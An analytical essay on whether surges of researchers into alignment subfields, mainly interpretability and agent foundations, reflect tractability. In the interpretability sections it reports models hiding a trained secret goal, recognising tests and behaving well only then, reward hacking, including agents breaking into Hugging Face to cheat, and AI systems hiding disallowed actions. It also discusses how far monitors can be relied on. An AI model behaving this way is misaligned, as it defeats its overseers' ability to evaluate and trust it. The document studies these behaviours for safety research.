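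When a subfield has other attractions, a surge of researchers is weaker evidence that it is tractable, even if those who believe in it are just as well informed. Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose that a surge happens only when people come to believe in a subfield, and that this happens in 50% of tractable subfields and 20% of intractable ones. A surge then has a likelihood ratio of 2.5 and raises a funder's estimate that the subfield is tractable from 20% to 38%. Now suppose that easy projects, good courses and safe careers are enough to cause a surge 70% of the time in either kind of subfield, and that belief matters only in the remaining 30%. The probability of a surge becomes 85% (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) in tractable subfields and 76% (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) in intractable ones. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.1, and a surge raises the funder's estimate only from 20% to 22%.

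### Too popular, yet short of people

In 2025, Nanda thought mechanistic interpretability was probably too popular compared with other alignment research. He gave three reasons for its popularity. It is "an enormous nerd snipe", a puzzle that clever people find hard to leave alone, and the romantic idea of understanding an alien mind attracts people who might do more good elsewhere. It also has better teaching materials than newer safety fields, and it needs only modest computing power.

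These reasons explain why too many people might enter interpretability, but they do not by themselves show that too many have. Showing that would require comparing what the next researcher would achieve in interpretability with what the same person would achieve in, say, testing models for dangerous abilities. In effect, Nanda argues that nothing in how people choose a field would stop them from entering interpretability once their time was better spent elsewhere. This argument is reasonable, and it carries some weight because Nanda has trained many of the newcomers and written some of the guides that brought them in.

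Nanda also insisted that the subfield still needs people. He thinks the world invests far too little in AI safety as a whole, so interpretability can have too few researchers even if its share of them is too large. McAleese's total of about 600 FTEs makes this plausible. On McAleese's figures, moving 30 people out of interpretability would shrink it by a quarter but add only 6% to the rest of technical AI safety. Recruiting new people to the neglected areas would avoid shrinking interpretability, if funders could find them.

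Nanda also pointed out that some people are much better suited to interpretability than to other projects, and a gifted interpretability researcher might be a mediocre policy analyst or theorist. His argument about popularity therefore applies mainly to people who could do several kinds of alignment work about equally well. They should probably lean towards the less crowded kinds.

He also did not want funders to take his doubts as a reason for large cuts. He had given up on proving that a model is safe by understanding all of it, but he doubted that any other method could prove it either. He still expected interpretability to help with testing models, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents.

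## Interpretability: what the added work achieved

The uses Nanda still expected from interpretability are modest compared with the subfield's original aim. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed to reverse-engineer language models, much as a programmer can turn a compiled program back into readable source code (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). With a full account of how a model produces its behaviour, researchers could explain its failures and perhaps predict those of future models.

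In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, set a more limited goal in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that the company wanted to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet strongly that a reliable "MRI for AI", a scan that could diagnose problems in even very advanced systems, would exist within five to ten years. Neither goal requires a full account of how a model works, just as a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing how every cell works. But Amodei did not define "reliably" or "most", so outsiders will struggle to tell whether Anthropic has met the 2027 target.

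Interpretability can also succeed as basic science, by making discoveries about neural networks even if those discoveries have no immediate use. Whether the surge was worthwhile depends a good deal on which of these aims one has in mind.

### Sparse autoencoders and probes

The obvious way to analyze a network is one neuron at a time. Early researchers found neurons in image models that responded to wheels or cars, and Amodei describes how a car neuron responds to wheel neurons in an earlier layer. When his colleagues began studying language models in 2021, most neurons seemed to respond to a mix of unrelated things.

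They explained this by *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons. With two neurons and three concepts, for example, the neurons' activations mark a point on a plane, and each concept can have its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two. If one concept is present, a reading along its direction gives 1, while readings along the others give −0.5, which the network can treat as zero. If two are present, both of their readings fall to 0.5. The scheme therefore works as long as few concepts are present at once. But each neuron takes part in two or three concepts, so anyone who studies a single neuron will be confused.

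Researchers built sparse autoencoders to undo this mixing. They run a large amount of text through a model and save the activations at one layer. Each activation is a list of numbers, *x*, which has 3,584 entries in Google's Gemma 2 9B. The autoencoder has many more features than that, often tens of thousands or even a million. Each feature has a reading direction *eᵢ* and an offset *bᵢ*, and its strength is

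*fᵢ* = max(0, *eᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*)

The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the active features alone, using a writing direction *dᵢ* for each:

*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts all the directions and offsets to reduce

loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy. The second penalises activity, so that usually only a few dozen features are active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The training does not specify which concepts to find. Afterwards, a person or another AI reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and names the feature.

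A probe is much simpler. To build one for harmful requests, a researcher collects requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, runs them through the model and saves the activations. A standard statistical method then finds one weight for each number in the activation, so that

probability of harm = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*w* · *x* + *b*)))

is close to 1 for the harmful requests and close to 0 for the rest. This needs very little computing, but a probe can find only the concept in its labels. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, and might turn up something that nobody thought to look for.

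### Why the autoencoders drew a crowd

Two results from 2023 made interpreting single neurons look hopeless. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls that when Anthropic scored neurons in a small language model from 0 to 14 for how well a person could understand them, the median neuron got 0. A project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. That year, Anthropic and others also showed that sparse autoencoders could extract features that people could name.

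The method also worked on large models. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for music that expresses discontent. Its researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of the model, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would leave many still to be found.

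Presentable results were also easy to produce. A researcher could change the design of an autoencoder, plot its copying error against the number of active features, and publish any improvement. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on this kind of work. Nanda and colleagues admit that in the first six months they learned little about whether autoencoders could make activations understandable in general. A perfect copy would have been very useful, but nobody knew how much a slightly smaller error helped.

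### Tests against simpler methods

A new method has to beat a *baseline*, the simplest existing method for the same job. DeepMind's team had good reason to expect sparse autoencoders to do this in detecting harmful requests. An ordinary probe can use any of thousands of numbers, including some that correlate with harmful requests only in its training examples. A probe limited to a few meaningful features is less likely to rely on such coincidences, so it should work better on unfamiliar requests.

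In March 2025 the team reported that this was wrong. It trained both kinds of probe on a Gemma 2 model and tested them on unfamiliar kinds of requests, including *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The ordinary probe was nearly perfect even on these. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fully fit its own training examples. With about 20 features it did well on familiar requests, but clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. Autoencoders trained specially on chat data closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse when they were given the autoencoder's copy of the activations, which suggests that the copying loses information about harm.

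Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. They concentrated on difficult conditions in which meaningful features should help: few training examples, very unequal numbers of yes and no answers, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. For each task, they picked whichever of five standard methods did best on held-out examples. Then they repeated the selection with autoencoder probes added to the list. The autoencoder probes won on some tasks, but adding them did not consistently improve the results. With 113 tasks, some wins will happen by luck, much like the false positives in depression genetics, so comparing results with and without the autoencoder probes was a better test than counting wins.

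These two results are not fully independent, because Nanda worked on both. Both also come from tests of autoencoders on tasks that suit probes, where researchers already know what to look for and have labelled examples.

An auditing game in 2025 came closer to the problem that alignment researchers care about. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. To create this goal, they first trained the model on invented documents about *reward models*, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. The documents described 52 flaws in these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting most of these flaws. It also exploited the rest, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of pleasing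 its grader and not just a set of habits.

Three of the four teams could inspect the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. The successful teams used several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal the goal. The game shows that an audit can work, but not how much the autoencoders contributed, because these teams also had the training data and four teams are too few to separate the two effects.

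Nanda and colleagues, who had themselves joined the rush into sparse autoencoder research, concluded that the method is powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but that a researcher with a specific question does better by collecting and studying examples. They gave autoencoder research a lower priority because it did not seem useful enough "to justify the field's levels of investment".

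### Hendrycks and Hiscott's criticism

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, went further and argued that the whole programme was based on a mistake. They compared a large model to the weather, a complex system that meteorologists forecast without tracking molecules. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation also has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

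Hendrycks and Hiscott also listed disappointing results. One popular method highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, but its output barely changed when researchers randomized some of the network's layers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a different set of texts. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that performed one task, and those parts worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott judged the returns from interpretability research so far to be "roughly nonexistent" and wanted it to receive less funding.

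The argument about size is weaker than it looks, because an investigator usually needs to explain one answer, not the entire model. Amodei gives the example of asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Anthropic's researchers could trace how "Dallas" activated "Texas", which together with "capital" activated "Austin". That explanation is short and useful even though the model is huge. Explaining single answers doesn't address the point about rare cases, since nobody knows in advance which answers will need explaining. Wiblin describes Nanda's hope that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be good enough if other safeguards caught what was missed. A critic can reply that a model with something to hide might well hide it in the part that researchers miss.

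In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, written for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic, Potts (2025) replied to sceptics that the number of success stories was rising fast. One reader of Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay offered a more specific reply, based on a study of a small model fine-tuned on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. Of 15 features that fine-tuning had added, 13 had almost no effect when the researchers removed them, as the critics would expect. But some groups of features that became active together had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. This is only one small study, but it suggests that some failures came from looking at features one at a time.

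The critics' best evidence also supports part of what they criticised. They cite DeepMind's finding that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent, but that baseline was a probe, which also reads a model's activations. The result therefore counts against trying to break a model into its smallest parts, but it supports looking inside the model. Hendrycks himself favours *representation engineering*, a close relative of probing that he helped to develop. It looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to monitor or change a model's behaviour.

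### Two laboratories change their aims

By December 2025, DeepMind's team largely agreed with that distinction. It gave up complete reverse-engineering as its goal and turned to what it called *pragmatic interpretability*. Under this approach, researchers choose a problem that matters for safety, find a task that measures progress on it in today's models, and try the simplest methods first.

Nanda and colleagues were disappointed with progress on the original aim, including their own. Sparse autoencoders still made large reconstruction errors that showed no sign of going away. When researchers switched off one part of a model to see what it did, other parts often compensated, which spoiled the experiment. Newer systems also write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so their behaviour no longer comes from a single pass through the network.

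Their leading example was Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well whenever it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a *steering vector*, the difference between a model's activations for two contrasting prompts, which researchers can add or subtract while the model is running. When the team subtracted a vector for "this is a test", the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

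The 8% is a rough figure. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but did not bring out the bad behaviour, so the result depends on the choice of vector. Steering can also have side effects that are hard to rule out. Still, 8% was much more informative than a false 0%, and Anthropic got it without understanding most of what was going on in the model.

Other researchers objected that this approach gives up on understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* points out that methods which look inside a model take more resources than methods that only read its output, yet have to compete with them. The winners survive whether or not they taught anyone how the model works. A reader of Nanda and colleagues' post argued that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs this way. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would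 be good for, and might never have developed them if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years.

Short-term tests can lead people to reject a good idea. Judged by what they could do in 1995, neural networks would have lost to simpler methods. But the argument from Newton relies on an example chosen after it had succeeded, and alchemists could have made the same case for patience. DeepMind's team called reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and asked that people judge it by what it can do, without asking everyone to stop. Lindsey's team is less strict. It often begins with open-ended curiosity and looks for an objective test only near the end.

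A year later, Anthropic turned toward safety work that produces results within 18 months. The reasons Lindsey gave on 3 December 2026 have more to do with how AI is changing than with disappointment. Safety staff have relied heavily on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take, so companies need to find out what was happening inside those AI systems at the time. These changes make interpretability more important, but they don't make it more tractable.

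### What works in 2026

The biggest technical advance of the year translates activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the model being studied. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second reconstructs the activation from that description alone. The researchers train both copies together and reward them when the reconstruction is close to the original. Like a sparse autoencoder, the system compresses an activation and then reconstructs it, but here the compressed form is text that anyone can read.

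Anthropic used the method before it released Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model had apparently worked out that it was being tested but did not mention it. The researchers checked these findings with independent techniques. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with the new tool did better than those without it. They could succeed even without access to the training data, which all three winning teams had in the 2025 auditing game.

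However, nothing in the training rewards a truthful description. The first copy can add a false detail and lose little reward, as long as the second can still rebuild the activation. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the tool may invent the thoughts it is supposed to reveal, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the text. The training rewards do not rule out such invention, so an auditor should treat a description as a lead to follow up.

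A related tool, the *Jacobian lens*, estimates which words the activity in a middle layer is pushing the model toward. It measures how small changes in that layer affect the output, averaged over many positions in text. Some positions give very noisy measurements. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by sorting activations into groups, measuring each group separately and largely discarding the groups that gave poor readings. The new version detects the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

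Probes also have a practical use. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies *reward hacking*, which is when an AI system gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The company built probes that detect the signal while the system is running. In one case of reward hacking in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to learn how to cheat on a test. Goodfire has a product to sell, so outside checks of its probes would be particularly valuable.

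Anthropic now regularly uses monitors that build on tools for turning activations into text. According to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That standard is hard to meet when harmful actions are rare. In an invented example, AI agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would miss five harmful actions and raise about 10,100 alarms, of which only 95 would be real. It would be very useful for deciding what to examine next, but it couldn't be allowed to shut down every agent it flags.

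Anthropic is therefore still some way from meeting Amodei's target. If "by 2027" meant the start of the year, the company is about to miss it. If it meant the end, the company has about a year to turn tools it does not yet trust on their own into ones that reliably detect most problems.

### Single neurons reconsidered

In October 2026 Cammarata argued that researchers had been wrong about neurons from the start. In 2019 he and Chris Olah had found a circuit in which an image model seemed to spread the concept of a car across unrelated dog neurons, and this circuit introduced the idea of superposition. He now thinks that they misread it, because no later part of the network recovers the car from those neurons. He knows of no other published circuit that has the right form. According to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), a famous neuron that responded to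 both cars and cats was detecting a V shape that they share.

Cammarata also retrained the image model with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in its last layer that are easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately, and about 7% have two related jobs. Many neurons that seem to mix several ideas turn out to represent a single idea that has broadened. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". He calls all this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

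Others had been moving in the same direction. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that researchers can trace a model's computation using as few of its own neurons as sparse autoencoder features. In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it added the word "John" in both cases. In Shone and Dunlap's samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

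Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested Cammarata's argument more carefully in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture of experts* model, which has many groups of neurons and uses only a few groups for each token (a word or part of one). When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the active neurons in those groups, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron does. From the description alone, another AI could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. This test was fairly easy, because the comparison was with random text, most of which has nothing to do with any given neuron. A harder test was to replace a neuron with a simulation based on its description. This undid 73% as much of the damage from removing the neuron as the best possible simulation could have.

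inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number of them:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
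| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Tigges and colleagues had also left out one group of neurons that is always active. When inneratom-ai included it, the rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

These measurements are consistent with Cammarata's main claim, which is about whether each neuron makes sense, but they show that readable neurons are far from a full account of a model. Even if all 286,000 neurons had a clear one-line description, somebody would still have to explain how they combine to produce a single token, and then the next. AI agents might eventually do much of this work. For now, the MIT Technology Review article reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than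 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that Potts, who had defended the field a year earlier, considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. testingthewaters adds that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the findings apply to those companies' unpublished designs. The surge has produced a more promising starting point for the aim of 2021, but not much else.

### Which results needed the surge?

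The record is better for practical safety tools, though much of what works is old or simple. Probes existed long before the surge of researchers. Anyone who can read a model's activations can make a steering vector from two prompts. Individual neurons, which have recently regained favor as a unit of analysis, were available to study from the beginning. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) found that neurons chosen by an AI agent or a simple similarity search generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

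The models changed most. In 2021 no language model could recognise that it was in a test and change its behaviour, so a method for suppressing this would have had no model to work on. Nanda and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for changing course. Natural language autoencoders depend on better models even more directly, because they consist of copies of the model under study, which has to be able to write a good description. Progress in interpretability therefore depended partly on advances that its own researchers could not supply, as progress in neural networks had depended on fast graphics chips.

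Somebody had to try the complicated methods to find out that the simple ones were as good, but this depended more on a few well-designed comparisons than on hundreds of people. DeepMind's team thinks it would have learned faster if it had tested autoencoders on practical tasks from the start instead of measuring their reconstruction error.

Natural language autoencoders are the best evidence that the surge was worthwhile. The method is new, it beat its baselines, and it borrows its basic design from the sparse autoencoder. Kantamneni, one of its three lead authors, had also led the study that found sparse autoencoders disappointing on 113 tasks. The method probably would not exist without people who had spent years learning what sparse autoencoders could and couldn't do. But its 20 authors could have come from a much smaller field, and most of them probably needed Anthropic's computers more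 than they needed several hundred colleagues elsewhere.

Basic science has gained the most. Researchers found that a model writing poetry plans its rhymes in advance, and that it uses some of the same internal concepts in different languages. Two students supervised by DeepMind's team were using sparse autoencoders to study why models make things up when they came across features that are active only when the model knows facts about the person or thing under discussion. By turning these features up or down, they could make a model invent an answer it would otherwise have declined to give, or refuse to answer an easy question. Another pair compared a model trained to reason at length with the ordinary model it came from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model reconsiders. When the pair let the ordinary model write and used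 the reasoning model only to decide when to reconsider, they recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. None of these discoveries took a large team, but a field with more students makes more of them.

If Cammarata is right, however, much of the surge went into a problem that barely existed. Much of the work on sparse autoencoders assumed that a network's own neurons were too tangled to study. Evidence supported that assumption, including the dismal scores of 2023, but Cammarata now blames those scores partly on poor tools. Few people went back to check, perhaps because autoencoders were producing publishable results. The delay was still shorter than in the genetics of depression, where a much weaker claim lasted more than fifteen years. Interpretability researchers can download an open model and test one another's claims within weeks. For example, inneratom-ai published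 its measurements 18 days after Tigges and colleagues' paper, in its first post on the forum LessWrong, and plans to test the 90% figure next.

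## Theoretical alignment research: departures and a $160 million grant

Researchers in the more mathematical parts of alignment rarely have such a quick way to test each other's claims. In 2024, while interpretability was still growing, their best-known group lost its employer. In 2026, a funder gave $160 million to a new organisation focused on theory. Unlike with the return of neural networks, nobody yet knows how this case will turn out.

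### Two hard problems

*Agent foundations* is mathematical research on what it means for something to have goals and make choices. Most theories of rational choice describe a decision-maker who stands outside the world, like someone playing a video game. An AI system is part of the world it acts on and can reason about its own program, which causes odd problems.

Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10, and decides by looking for proofs about what each choice would lead to. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. So if the agent is going to take the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true. Some simple agents can prove this absurd statement and take the $5 because of it. A better definition of "what would happen if I did this" would prevent the mistake. Researchers also want a precise definition of a goal. Without one, nobody can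 say exactly what it would mean for an AI system to keep its goals as it becomes more capable.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, described it in 2021 with the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The owners watch through a camera, but a thief could take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the lens. The AI may know this has happened, and the owners want a way to get it to tell them.

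They can train it to answer by rewarding correct answers in cases they understand. But two very different habits earn the same reward in those cases. The AI could learn to say what is true, or to say what a person looking at the camera would believe. The two differ only when something has fooled the camera, and the owners have no correct answers for those cases to train it on. (A probe trained on people's labels has the same weakness.)

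### MIRI's exit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. According to a later strategy update (MIRI, 2024), it moved most of its effort in 2017 to a new research programme that relied more on engineering. By the end of 2020, one of its leaders, Nate Soares, wrote that this programme had "largely failed". MIRI kept supporting agent foundations on a smaller scale while it looked for a better plan, and in 2023 it turned to policy and communications.

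MIRI gave two reasons: it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and officials had taken its warnings about human extinction more seriously than it expected. In a poll of most of its researchers that autumn, the median guess was that AI with general human-level abilities was nine years away. One staff member added a dissenting note, arguing that MIRI could still contribute most through research in the medium to long term.

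In mid-2024 MIRI announced that the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become more doubtful that such work would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI considered giving the team a new focus or handling the finances of an independent group, but decided to part ways. In August, Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for over a month and had no funding yet. He had spent much of his research time that year on the decision and then on applications.

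MIRI therefore entered 2025 without an agent foundations team. In December 2024, a member of its communications staff replied to a post by Roko that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". The people who left planned to continue as independent researchers, and a supporter who was helping them find a legal home expected that most of them would be able to.

Soares and Yudkowsky's pessimism deserves some weight because they had spent a decade on this kind of research and had every reason to want it to succeed. But they mainly doubted that there was enough time, and did not say that the problems were insoluble. A member of MIRI's staff commented that he was still glad the work existed. In a discussion of the MIRI (2025) fundraiser, another employee said the team had been "a slam dunk at the time" and that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions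 of agency.

A funder should also not count each departure as a separate opinion, since a single decision by MIRI's leaders ended these researchers' jobs. Outsiders seem to have drawn a broader conclusion from that decision. One theorist whom MIRI had supported complained that when the field's pioneer admitted defeat, many people concluded that every approach of that kind was doomed.

### Wentworth's selection argument

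The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) offered an explanation of why people leave such problems, one that doesn't depend on whether anyone could solve them. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he imagined two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who have just finished computer science degrees and each get a few months of training or a small grant. Alice works on ELK, and Bob works on *debate*, a proposal in which two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge, in the hope that the honest side will win.

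After a few months Alice understands why ELK is hard, correctly sees that she has no way to approach it, and moves to technical work on AI policy. Bob has some small but tangible results, so he carries on, and funders keep paying him. They can easily see that he is making progress on something, but it is very hard to measure whether it matters for human survival. If Alice had stayed, she would probably have burned out, or her funders would have noticed that she had no results.

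This effect can be strong. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 people work on each problem. Each year, 80% of those on the easy problem get their funding renewed, but only 20% of those on the hard one do. A newcomer replaces each person who leaves. Newcomers choose a problem by tossing a coin. After one year the easy problem has 65 of the 100 researchers. After three it has 76, and in the long run it settles at 80. Nobody in this example prefers easy work, and the split would be the same whichever problem was more valuable.

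Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problems could still be the right ones to work on. So the selection argument alone shows only that the number of researchers working on something is a poor guide to the value of their work. His conclusion that the field has gone wrong also depends on most of the popular work missing the problems that matter. He assumes this in the essay and links to the case for it.

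He thought selection was the largest cause, but not the only one. A third newcomer, Carol, notices that tampering with sensors can make a failure undetectable, which leaves researchers with no feedback. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve ELK without relying on accurate sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she finds a justification, for example that her work will help align near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder problem.

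Wentworth also blamed recruitment. He said most newcomers came through university effective altruism clubs and were fairly typical science and engineering students. He thought the hard problems needed roughly the skills of a physicist with a doctorate, and he wanted to recruit people with those skills and keep them in a mostly separate community.

### Is it wrong to work where progress is possible?

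One reviewer of Wentworth's essay answered that much of what he criticised is "correct prioritization by tractability". If Alice has no way to make progress on ELK, ten more people like her will achieve nothing, however important it is. Bob's results might make AI systems a little easier to supervise, and those systems might later help with ELK. On this view, Alice was right to leave, and a funder who paid her to stay would have wasted the money. Wentworth treats the hope of help from future AI as one of Carol's excuses, but it could equally be a sound plan, depending on how soon AI can do this research and whether people can trust it to.

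Another objection is that Wentworth assumes he knows which problems matter. One reader thought he was far too confident about both of his examples. Theorists have shown that particular methods can fail in the worst case, but nobody has proved that every workable method must fail. Researchers may be giving up at the first serious obstacle.

The history of debate, as Geoffrey Irving described it to 80,000 Hours in 2026, partly supports this reader. Irving helped develop the proposal, and at OpenAI he hired Beth Barnes, who ran experiments in which people debated physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. Her team found and fixed several ways for a dishonest debater to win, then found one it couldn't fix. The dishonest debater could present a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither debater could locate, so the judge would hear a plausible case and no specific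 rebuttal. Irving thinks the same flaw could affect any method in which AI systems help to supervise themselves, and he knows of no good solution.

So people doing the kind of work Wentworth assigned to Bob reached a hard and general problem by running quick experiments. Wentworth could fairly reply that they then got stuck, but they learned exactly where the difficulty was, which Alice might not have done in a few months of thinking.

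Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, argued that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people make progress anyway. Wentworth replied that the amount of bad work worried him less than its popularity. But he made an exception for interpretability, which he thought was plausibly on track to handle the core problems of alignment if it had about ten times as much time as he expected it to have. His complaint therefore doesn't fully apply to the subfield that drew the most researchers.

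Some of Wentworth's facts are also in dispute. The reviewer who defended tractability wrote that he was wrong about things anyone could check, including the technical background of people in the MATS training programme. The reviewer also pointed out that the field had grown every year, including many approaches to agent foundations. Opinion about Wentworth's essay was split even at ILIAD, a theory conference he held up as a model.

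A more sympathetic reviewer liked much of the essay but questioned its treatment of research as an attack on one big problem. The reviewer argued that people with well-developed taste can do valuable work by following their curiosity, even if they never decide to confront the hardest part. If that is right, sorting people into those who face the problem and those who avoid it will misjudge some of the best researchers.

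### Evidence that could decide between them

MATS could use its application records to settle the argument about recruits. The selection argument takes more work to test, but funders hold most of the data. They could ask independent experts to judge how much insight old grant reports, including reports of failure, offer into a hard problem. They could then check whether those judgements or the number of finished papers better predicts who got more money. If the number of papers is a much better predictor, selection is at work.

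That would not show whether the surviving work was worthless. To find out, somebody would have to check five or ten years later which results researchers on the hard problems had used. In the discussion of his essay, Wentworth similarly suggested judging a piece of work by whether it would still be relevant once people had solved the rest of the problem. The flaw Barnes found would probably still be relevant, since any scheme that relies on AI systems to explain themselves has to deal with it.

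His claim about skill is the easiest to test. If strong physicists and mathematicians spend time on ELK and agent foundations and soon find promising approaches, the field was recruiting the wrong people. If they also drift towards proving neat theorems about easier questions, lack of skill was not the main obstacle. Until 2026, very few such people had tried.

### A large bet on theory

Resolution, a non-profit that launched in 2026 under the name Sequent, planned to change that. Irving, its chief scientist, had held the same position at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Daniel Murfet, one of its founders, had given up a tenured position in pure mathematics to work on alignment. Resolution planned to have a handful of research directors reporting to Irving but with a good deal of independence. In its founding post, it said it wanted to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and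 have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that $108 million of the $160 million is unconditional and $52 million depends on successful hiring and the need for computing power. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, and confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation.

*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published by the funder, Coefficient Giving, describes the grant as its largest ever for AI safety. The grant is nearly as much as the $168 million it committed in 2024 to all its technical AI safety, security and field-building work. But the whole budget has grown quickly, and the funder expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It said it was hurrying because very powerful AI may arrive within a few years and because organisations need time to grow before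 an expected wave of new donations.

Neither reason is about whether theory is tractable. Coefficient Giving says it makes large bets where it has high conviction, so the grant presumably reflects a favourable view of Irving and his plan. Resolution itself knows of no single approach that is highly likely to work, but hopes that one of several will. It would also consider strong evidence that alignment is too hard to solve in time a useful result, and it wants to be independent of the AI companies partly so that it can say so loudly.

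The grant funds more than a revival of MIRI's programme. Agent foundations is one of about six initial research areas, along with learning theory, complexity theory, philosophy, the personalities that models acquire in training, and ways of supervising AI systems that outperform people. Debate belongs to the last area, so the largest grant for theory partly funds the problem that Wentworth used as his example of easy work.

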